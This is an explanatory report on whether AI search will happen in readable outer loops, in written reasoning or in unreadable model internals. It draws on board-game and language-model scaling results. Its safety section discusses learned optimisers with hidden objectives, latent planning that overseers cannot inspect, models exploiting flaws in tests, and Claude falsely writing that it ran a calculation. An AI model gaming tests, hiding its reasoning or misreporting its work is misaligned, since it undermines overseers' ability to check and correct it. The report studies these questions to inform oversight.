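# Search at run time or capability trained into the model: which will competition favour?

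## Three places where an AI system can search

In artificial intelligence, search means generating several candidate answers or plans, scoring them and keeping the best. A chess program searches when it works through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A system can also reach a good answer with little or no search if it has been trained to produce good answers directly. Training and search can partly replace each other, so a system with more training may need less search, and a weaker system may catch up by searching more. For large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the balance between training and search affects what an answer costs and how much people can find out about how the system reached it.

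Suppose a faulty calendar program never gives February 29 days, and we have a set of tests that a correct version would pass. An ordinary script could ask a language model for a patch (a proposed change to the code) 100 times, test each patch on a fresh copy of the program, and submit one that passes. Alternatively, the script could ask only once, and the model could write out a long passage of reasoning before it answers. It might draft a rule that makes every fourth year a leap year, try the rule on 2100, find that it wrongly makes 2100 a leap year, and draft another. Or the model could read the faulty code and output the right patch at once, with no visible deliberation.

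The script is a search run by code outside the model. The long passage is a search in the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If the immediate patch involved a search, that search took place in the model's unwritten internal computation, but the model may simply have learned how to fix this kind of bug.

The scorer is the test or function that ranks the candidates. It is also called a verifier when it checks correctness, as the calendar tests do. The script is an outer loop, which is ordinary code outside the model that calls the model many times, keeps state between calls and selects among its outputs. In this report, the harness, or scaffold, is all the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and any outer loop. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, however, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) use "harness"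 only for the procedure that calls the model repeatedly.

Outer loops of this kind are in use. When Anthropic released its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in September 2025, it tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems from real software projects. With a simple harness consisting of a command line and a file editor, the model solved 77.2% of them. Anthropic then added an outer loop that sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded every patch that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used a separate scoring model to choose among the rest. The score rose to 82.0%.

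Regression tests check that what used to work still works, but they give little evidence of whether a patch fixes the reported bug. Several patches therefore usually pass, and a scorer has to choose between them. A correct patch among the 100 is useless if the scorer cannot identify it. Generating the attempts also costs money. In *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), sampling ten patches per problem on the same benchmark cost an average of $1.52 to $2.93 per problem, depending on the model and the harness, when every attempt started from scratch.

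### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that transforms its input layer by layer using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this randomness, 100 identical requests can yield 100 different patches. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the text and the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes from the text, grow.

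Training sets the weights, and much of it is imitation. The developer supplies an example of good output, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that output more probable. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, does this with enormous quantities of existing text. Distillation does it with the output of another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a "student" learning to copy a more powerful "teacher". Reinforcement learning requires a way to score results rather than examples to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or the known answer to a sum, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

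Developers could therefore use the calendar tests in either of two ways. In an outer loop, the tests filter patches each time somebody asks for a repair. In reinforcement learning, they grade patches during training, and what the model learns from the grades stays in its weights. Reinforcement learning is a kind of search done in advance over many practice problems. The developer keeps the result but discards most of the individual candidates.

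A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out extended reasoning before it acts or answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the writing helps. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back in. The written reasoning serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training changes the reasoning text only insofar as doing so leads to better answers.

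All of this uses computation, at two different times. The developer uses training compute once, to produce the model. Whoever runs the model uses inference compute, also called test-time compute, each time it runs. Sampling 100 patches takes roughly 100 times as much inference compute as sampling one, and a long passage of reasoning takes far more than a bare answer. The immediate patch takes the least inference compute, and its quality comes almost entirely from training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from inference compute, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more initial training.

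The terms used in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Anthropic listed its 77.2% result as using "no test-time compute", although the model had a budget of 200,000 tokens for reasoning, because "test-time compute" there refers only to parallel attempts. The word "internal" is even easier to misread. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one model to play chess and other games and used it in all three ways: under the control of an outside tree-search program, writing out a search tree as text, and choosing a move without either. Their "internal" search is the written tree, which anybody can read. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts it as "internal scaling" when a model adjusts the length of its output to the difficulty of the task. Computation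 that never appears as text is usually called "latent". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines latent planning as internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what the model generates and that behavioural tests cannot detect.

### Why the place matters for safety

Anyone who opens the repair script can see its objective, which is to pass a set of tests. The candidates are 100 files on a disk, and the stopping rule is a line of code that ends the loop after the hundredth candidate. A supervisor can add a test, forbid changes to the payment system, read the rejected patches or halt the run at the fortieth patch without knowing anything about neural networks.

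An observer has to infer the criterion by which a trained model chooses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out this problem in theory before today's language models existed. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, and the model it produces may be one too. Programmers choose the training algorithm's objective, but such a model's own objective is whichever one training found that performed well on the training problems. Once training ends, only the model's own objective affects what it does.

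Hubinger and colleagues give the example of mazes in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it behaves the same way in those mazes in either case. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The same doubt applies to a model trained on software tests. It may have learned to fix bugs or to produce code that passes tests, and where the tests are thorough, nobody can tell which. Hubinger and colleagues add that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A correct patch that appears at once is therefore no evidence of whether the model compared alternatives.

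One remedy they consider is to write the search by hand and have the model supply only the objective. The more optimisation the explicit code does, the less the model has to do. They think this reduces the pressure towards hidden search but guarantees nothing, because a learned objective can still go wrong in situations unlike those in training. Anthropic's loop for Sonnet 4.5 is an example. Its last step uses a scoring model to make the choice, so a reader of the code can see that the highest score wins but not what earns a high score.

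A more basic limit is that people can read the loop around a capable model without learning what the model plans inside each call. The script receives only the 100 finished patches. If they all contain the same subtle flaw and no test checks for it, selecting among them cannot remove it, whether the flaw came from ignorance or from something more like intent.

Researchers have direct but modest evidence that models plan without writing the plan down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", and it then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green",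 it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". These changes show that the target word influenced the words before it. This comes close to search, since the model evidently had more than one candidate available, but the experiment does not show how it ranked them.

So far, researchers have observed only short-range planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied open models of the Qwen-3 family and found that the largest they examined in detail, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an" rather than "a" because it was about to write "accountant". On couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds planning to be more widespread, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models, some with as few as a billion weights. Choosing a rhyme before starting a seven-word line is still much simpler than following a concealed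 strategy. However, the tools for detecting plans are also limited. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes hours of human effort on prompts of a few dozen words. The absence of long plans in such studies is therefore weak evidence that much larger models don't make them.

Written reasoning falls between the script and the activations in how well an overseer can check it. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand this text because the model learned its language from human writing. An overseer can therefore often see which patches the model considered and why it dropped them, and models that exploit a flaw in their tests frequently write in their reasoning that they are doing so. But the record is incomplete. Relevant reasoning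 may stay in the activations while the text looks harmless, and future training could pull the text away from ordinary language. The text can also be false: Anthropic found that Claude, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation when its activations showed no trace of one. A line of code that rejects a patch causes the rejection, but a written reason is only evidence of the cause, usually good and sometimes wrong.

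### Two questions that run together

"Trained-in" capability therefore covers two very different things. If a developer deletes the 100-patch script and trains a reasoning model that does as well alone, the code no longer runs the search, but much of the search may still happen each time somebody asks for a repair, in text that an overseer can read. If the developer then moves to a design that carries its reasoning forward as numbers and writes none of it, there may be just as much search, but an overseer could inspect hardly any of it.

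Competition could preserve search at run time and still make it unreadable. Arguments about efficiency mostly concern whether search survives, not whether it stays readable. A company that wants cheaper or better answers has a reason to care how much computation each answer takes, but a much weaker reason to care whether a supervisor can follow that computation.

The best-known argument about the long-run direction of AI bears only on whether search will survive. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named two such methods, search and learning, and said that both seem to scale without limit. His examples combine them in very different proportions. The program that beat the world chess champion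 Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search and little learning. Success in the board game Go came from search together with a value function that programs learned by playing against themselves.

People sometimes cite Sutton's essay against hand-built harnesses, and its argument does count against those that encode a programmer's ideas about how to solve a problem. It doesn't count against a loop that merely samples, tests and selects, because such a loop gets better as computation gets cheaper, which is the property Sutton recommends. The essay argues that both search and training scale, but not how much search a given amount of training can replace.

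## What board games show about trading training for search

Board games have given researchers their most precise measurements of how much search a given amount of training can replace. An experimenter can vary how long a game-playing program trains and how many positions it examines before each move, then let the versions play thousands of games against one another. The results are converted into Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Only gaps between players rated in the same pool are meaningful.

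### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Many of these programs choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The program grows a tree with the current position at its root and possible future positions on its branches. A neural network guides the growth. For any position, it outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). The program repeats a cycle of four steps, called a simulation:

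1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising move at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree, with the network's probabilities for the moves available there.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position. Older programs played random moves to the end of the game instead and took the result.
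4. Back up. The program carries the estimate back along the path to the root and updates the visit count and average value of every move on the way, reversing the estimate at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has barely tried. A standard rule picks the move with the highest value of

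Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 12. Ten simulations tried a move with probability 0.6 and average value 0.50, and two tried a move with probability 0.3 and average value 0.48. The first move scores 0.69 and the second 0.83, so the next simulation tries the second. As that move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and its average value counts for more. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

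AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses the same search to train the network. It starts with random weights and plays against itself. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% but the search spent 70% of its visits there, training pushes the probability towards 70%. Training also pushes the value estimates towards the game's actual result. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better examples for the next round.

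Generating these practice games takes by far the most compute of any part of the process. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it typically requires hundreds of network evaluations per position. Most of the compute used to train such a program therefore goes to search that the developer runs in advance.

### An exchange rate measured in Hex

Andy Jones directly measured the trade between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. The rules are simple, there are no draws, and a larger board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved snapshots of them at intervals during training, 2,800 in all.

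On every board size, strength stayed flat until the model had enough training to beat random play, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that a player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Training may therefore work somewhat like drawing more candidate strategies and keeping the best, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

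To measure how training compute trades against test-time compute, Jones gave snapshots search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position. With a single node, the network evaluates only the current position and the program plays from the network's policy. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, until the tree had shrunk to one node.

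Consider a model that searches 512 nodes per move. If the network stays the same size, so that each node costs the same, Jones's rate gives the following line of equal strength:

| Training compute | Nodes searched per move |
|---|---|
| 1× | 512 |
| 10× | about 34 |
| 100× | about 2 |
| 200× | 1 |

Beyond this point, more training makes the program stronger but cannot reduce the compute needed for each move, unless a smaller network can do the same work. Conversely, a program with only a tenth of the training can make up the difference by searching 15 times as much on every move.

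The two columns use very different amounts of computation. Searching 512 nodes instead of 34 takes 478 more network evaluations on one move, which is trivial compared with a training run ten times as long. Jones explains that search at test time optimises for a single position, whereas training has to optimise over the whole distribution of positions that might arise. The program discards most of the search after the move but reuses the training on every later move. Which option takes less computation overall therefore depends on how many moves the program will play.

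Jones's figure comes from one game, small boards and one training recipe. It also describes models that were still improving with more compute. Near perfect play, neither more training nor more search can help much.

### Adding search to a trained model

Search can make a network play much better. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which used the same kind of search, and 3,055 for its network alone. The network alone rated slightly below the earlier AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144. If Jones's Hex slope held in Go, closing the 2,130-point gap through training alone would take about 18,000 times as much training compute. Nobody has shown that it does hold, so the figure indicates only roughly how much search contributed.

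Language models benefit from the same outer loop. The board-game model of Schultz and colleagues can play with or without search. It has 2.7 billion weights and learned entirely from game records written as text, with moves scored by conventional game engines. For the external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at each new position. The model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each one. It also works out the board after a move, so in chess the search needs no separate program that encodes the rules.

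| Chess program | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| With 1,000 simulations | 3,157 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |

The first 100 simulations, which took 100 extra model calls on every move, added only 65 points. Each doubling of the search after that added about 50. Schultz and colleagues found two ways to gain almost as much as the first 100 simulations without the extra calls. Scoring each move by the average of the model's predictions, instead of its single most likely prediction, added 48 points. The other way was a modest increase in size and training. The 2.7-billion-weight model rated 55 points above a 1-billion-weight version that had seen less training data. They needed the longer searches to go much higher with the model they had.

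In the same experiments, this kind of search achieved little without learning. With 100 simulations, a basic version that treated all moves as equally promising and evaluated positions by random play had a chess rating of 805, more than 2,000 points below the version that used the model. In Connect Four, a much simpler game, the model alone rated only 98 points above basic tree search, and 100 simulations added 244 points.

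Schultz and colleagues estimated these chess ratings from games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at several strength settings, and tied the scale to ratings for fast chess. Their searching programs are too slow to play at that speed, so the ratings reflect how good their moves are with ample time, not how well they would do under fast-chess time limits.

Schultz and colleagues taught the model internal search, in which it writes out the search tree itself, by training it further on example trees. They built these from positions that Stockfish had scored, following up to five promising moves at each point and looking up to three moves ahead, and turned each tree into a string of text. After this training, the model could produce a tree of a requested width and depth in a single call and then choose a move. Its trees had the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one position,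 it first rated a losing or drawing move highest, then found the only winning move after writing out three lines of play one step further.

Schultz and colleagues showed that both forms of search work on one model, whose playing strength rose with the length of the internal search it wrote out, just as it rose with the number of external simulations. However, they measured the external search in simulations and the internal search in tokens, and never compared the two at equal cost. The searches also differed greatly in size. The largest internal search they tested considered four moves at each point to a depth of two, or about 20 future positions, while the external search ran up to 2,000 simulations. They also did not test whether a larger model without search could have reached the same strength for the same money.

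### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a chess program can play through training alone, without looking ahead. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score moves and positions from 10 million games, producing 15 billion data points, and trained Transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict the scores. Their program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It did not fully reproduce Stockfish's judgement, and they concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach.

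In chess research, "searchless" means that a program builds no tree of future moves. Some searchless programs still evaluate every legal move and play the one with the best score, which is a search one move deep. The versions of Ruoss's networks that Monroe and colleagues used for comparison work this way. A pure policy program instead runs its network once and plays the move with the highest probability.

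Monroe and colleagues did as well with the pure policy method. They trained a Transformer with 191 million weights on self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, which searched 600 nodes per move. Their design treats each square as a separate token and adjusts how strongly squares influence one another according to the position.

| Searchless program | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
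|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss's largest network, all legal moves | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela's older network, policy only | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Monroe's network, policy only | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Monroe's network, all legal moves | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

Monroe's policy program used less than a fiftieth of the computation of Ruoss's largest network and played slightly better, though it solved slightly fewer puzzles. Some of the reduction comes from running the network once per move instead of about 20 times, and the rest comes from better design and training. An exchange rate like Jones's assumes a fixed network design, but designs improve, and each improvement lets a program reach the same strength with less search.

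The table also shows why ratings from different studies cannot be compared directly. Ruoss's program is rated 2,895 against people, about 2,926 on the scale used by Schultz and colleagues, and 2,299 in this tournament between programs.

Search makes up for some of the weaknesses of a poorer network. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reported that the project's best Transformer was nearly 300 Elo stronger without search than its best network of the older, convolutional kind, which passes information only between neighbouring squares. Monroe and colleagues found a similar gap of 278 points between their network and an older one. When they put the two networks into the full engine with its tree search, the advantage was a little over 100 points. The conditions differed, and frequent draws between strong engines reduce rating differences, but the gap should narrow somewhat if search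 can replace training.

All these networks learned from programs that searched. In their early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the searching program that supplied the games mattered far more than the kind of network inside it. A searchless program needs little computation per move because the programs it learned from have already done a great deal of search, but its users can see only a list of probabilities from that search.

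### Stockfish and Leela

In computer chess competitions, each team chooses a mix of training and search. The two best-known engines use very different mixes, as *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes. Stockfish examines a huge number of positions and scores each one with a small, fast evaluator. Leela examines far fewer, using a large network that is slow to run but evaluates each position much better. Schultz and colleagues put AlphaZero at about 10,000 simulations per move and traditional engines at up to millions.

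Stockfish uses an older kind of search called alpha-beta. It works through moves and replies, and abandons a line once it can prove the line is worse than an alternative it has already found. For example, if the opponent can answer a move by taking the queen for nothing, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies.

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluator was a formula that experts hand-wrote from chess concepts. With this evaluator, Stockfish lost two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the most prestigious contest between chess programs. Leela beat it 53.5 to 46.5 in 2019 and 52.5 to 47.5 in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back that summer, still using its hand-written evaluator.

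Stockfish then adopted a small neural network, a technique from shogi programs. A typical chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of starting again, and the network runs efficiently on ordinary processors. The developers trained it on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches, so a quick evaluation of a position now gave some of the benefit of searching it. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network added more than 80 Elo in the project's early tests.

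Stockfish has won every season of the championship since then. In the 2025 final it beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5. In the next final, in 2026, it beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41 for its 12th title in a row, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. Leela came third in the qualifying league with 31 points, behind Stockfish's 35 and Reckless's 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines fast search with a small network.

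Leela remains close to Stockfish, however. It used Transformer networks to win three of the championship's shorter events between January 2023 and September 2024, beating Stockfish in one of the finals. In November 2026, Stockfish won the final of another of these events 12.5 to 11.5.

Leela's large network also provides much of the training data for Stockfish's small one. For version 14, released in 2021, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By version 17, they were calling Leela's data essential for training their networks. According to the team, version 18 used more than 100 billion positions from Leela's data. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

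The leading engine therefore combines heavy training with heavy search. The large network is used only before the engine's release, and a small network that reproduces part of its judgement evaluates every position in a very large search. Running the large network at each position would give better evaluations, but of far fewer positions. Leela's developers have also kept search, although their network alone could beat almost any human. Every winner of the championship has used search.

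Competition among chess engines has also left Stockfish's search in open code that any programmer can read, but it has made the scoring of positions harder to understand. The old scoring formula used concepts that a chess player would recognise. The developers removed the last of it in 2023, so every evaluation now comes from a neural network.

The championships are still a poor measure of efficiency. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics cards, so the result depends partly on what hardware the organisers provide. In the season that Leela won in early 2020, Stockfish had 88 processor cores and Leela had four graphics cards. The teams also differ in resources. Volunteers have given Stockfish more than 20,900 years of processor time for testing changes, and part of its lead may come from that testing rather than from its balance between training and search.

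### Why games may mislead

A chess program can try out a move without consequences because the rules determine what the board will look like afterwards. Schultz and colleagues showed that a model can learn such rules almost perfectly. Even on randomly generated boards that would never arise in normal play, it predicted the next position correctly 99.6% of the time. At that rate, a line of 20 moves stays free of errors about 92% of the time. A model that predicted the effects of a business decision or an email correctly 95% of the time would be impressive, but only 36% of its 20-step lines would be free of errors, so most of its predictions deep in the search tree would be wrong.

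Every finished game also gives the value network a correct result to learn from, even though the network makes mistakes in the middle of a game. If the search keeps steering towards a position that the network overrates, the program loses games and training lowers the estimate. Nobody can score an essay or a research plan with that certainty. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design a good value function for general conversation is an open question. They also point out that their method needs large amounts of game data and a reliable engine to label it.

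A fixed task favours training. A network trained on chess meets the same pieces, board and goal in every game, so each improvement stays useful. Even a small change to the task can matter. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces in the starting position, the model of Schultz and colleagues rated 70 points above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, although the two were practically level in ordinary chess. Schultz and colleagues suggest this was because their model's training included Chess960 games. A tree search needs only the new starting position and the rules, though it will also play worse if its evaluator was not trained on such positions.

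Board games have exact rules and perfect scores, which make search look better than it would be in most practical work. They also offer a fixed task and unlimited practice, which make training look better too. These biases may not cancel out, so we can't assume that Jones's rate of 10 to 15 between training and search applies to language models, whose tasks vary widely and often have no reliable score.

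## How far extra thinking replaces a bigger language model

A language model can use extra inference compute in more ways than a board-game program can. The model can write out more reasoning before it answers or revise an earlier answer, and software can sample many independent answers and choose one, or search through partial solutions. How much training these methods can replace depends mainly on whether the model already has some chance of success and whether anyone can recognise a good answer.

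### Sampling many answers

The calendar script, which requested 100 patches and submitted one that passed, is an example of repeated sampling. Researchers often measure the results by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in 10 tries and a 99% chance in 90.

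This formula applies to a single problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* points out that putting a benchmark's average success rate into it exaggerates the gain, because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the problems and never succeeds on the other half. The average is still 5%, but 90 attempts per problem solve only about half the benchmark. On a real benchmark, the model might solve some problems once in 10 attempts and others once in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts tends to solve a few more.

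Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that pass@k rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, according to *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, an unsigned online guide. In one experiment, an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

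Something still has to pick the right answer out of the 250. When answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers, a program can take the most common one. Voting needs no scorer, but it fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30% of attempts reach the right number and 40% make the same mistake, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues found that voting and learned scorers stopped improving after several hundred samples, although the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing.

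If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, more sampling makes it likelier that some answer will pass, but a passing answer is no more likely to be right. Suppose the tests for the calendar program accept every correct patch and 2% of the wrong ones. If 5% of patches are correct, then out of 100 patches, about 5 correct patches and 1.9 wrong ones pass. A patch that passes is therefore correct about 72% of the time, whether the script found it on the third try or the three-hundredth. For a harder bug that the model fixes once in 1,000 attempts, only about 5% of the patches that pass the same tests would be correct.

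In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and used a more thorough set to find out how many of the accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models produced more of these false positives. A weak model with unlimited attempts could therefore still be less accurate than a sufficiently strong model with one. If accepting a wrong program did some harm, the best number of attempts was often small.

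A model gains more from generating many answers when a better scorer chooses among them. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined many unreliable scorers, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Using the combined score to choose among answers brought an open model with 70 billion parameters to about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The method works only to the extent that the scorers make different mistakes.

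### Searching, revising and thinking for longer

A program can also search step by step within an answer. It asks the model for several possible next steps, has a scorer grade each partial solution, continues from the best ones and drops the rest. The scorer is usually a process reward model, which is another model trained to judge intermediate steps. This avoids using compute to finish solutions that went wrong early. But half a proof is hard to judge, and a more thorough search is more likely to find steps that the scorer overrates. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that heavy search could make results worse on easy problems.

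In revision, the model receives its previous answer, perhaps with an error message or test results, and writes a new one. Unlike independent samples, each attempt can build on the last. Without reliable feedback, though, the model may change a correct answer to a wrong one or keep repeating the same answer. The basic version of the revision model that Snell and colleagues trained turned correct answers into wrong ones more than a third of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, and needed a separate model to end the run after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

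With longer written reasoning, a model uses an allowance of tokens to work through a question and gives one answer. Developers mostly teach this through reinforcement learning, but a user can also force it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called budget forcing. Software shortens the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or prolongs it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait". The paper's model, s1-32B, has 32 billion weights and scored higher when it was allowed to reason for longer.

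*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1-32B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with token limits ranging from 500 to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell.

One likely reason some models stop benefiting from extra thinking is that they have no practice in using more of it. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models benefited from extra reasoning only up to about the longest they had produced in training, so a model that had never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens would gain nothing from a million. Tillman thinks developers have learned to get past this limit only in the last year, and perhaps only in some fields.

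A long chain of reasoning also takes a long time, because the steps must run one after another. Several agents working in parallel finish sooner but use more compute. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents in a cooperating "swarm" helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). In one case, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time.

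### How much training the extra thinking replaces

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined five techniques, including repeated sampling, tree search and written reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for coding competitions, could make up for being trained with a tenth of the compute by sampling about 30 times as much. They thought combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, since many techniques work in overlapping ways.

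They made an exception for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can check an answer with little compute and failed attempts do no damage. For these tasks, they thought a million times as much inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute would then take about 100 times as much inference compute to replace. That is a worse rate than for other tasks, but the trade-off continues over a much wider range.

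Snell and colleagues grouped competition mathematics problems by difficulty and chose the best way to spend inference compute on each group. They then compared a small model using extra inference with a model about 14 times its size that answered once, keeping total computation equal. The small model could win on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little and the larger model won. This is consistent with the formula for pass@k, in which extra attempts add little when the chance of success on each one is close to zero.

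Reasoning models show a similar limit. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) measured the accuracy of 19 open models against their compute, counted in arithmetic operations instead of tokens. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, accuracy levelled off below 10^16 operations. On AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it kept rising for longer, but extra inference still could not enable a model to solve problems that were too complex for it.

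*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published benchmark results to give a more recent estimate of how far inference can make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper was a project for a fellowship run by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a limit would be much less effective if developers could match larger models by using more inference with a permitted one.

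The two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) that Ruiloba Portilla reports. The corrected factor is almost the same as Jones's factor of 15 in Hex, but the match may well be luck. Ruiloba Portilla averages the ten best results in each range of token use, and so compares different models from different developers. Many of the training figures are outside estimates.

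Tokens are also a rough measure of compute. Producing one token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses, so a smaller model needs less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a widely used recipe for dividing training compute between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many weights. If the models in this comparison followed that rule, the smaller one would need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute to produce 14.4 times as many tokens.

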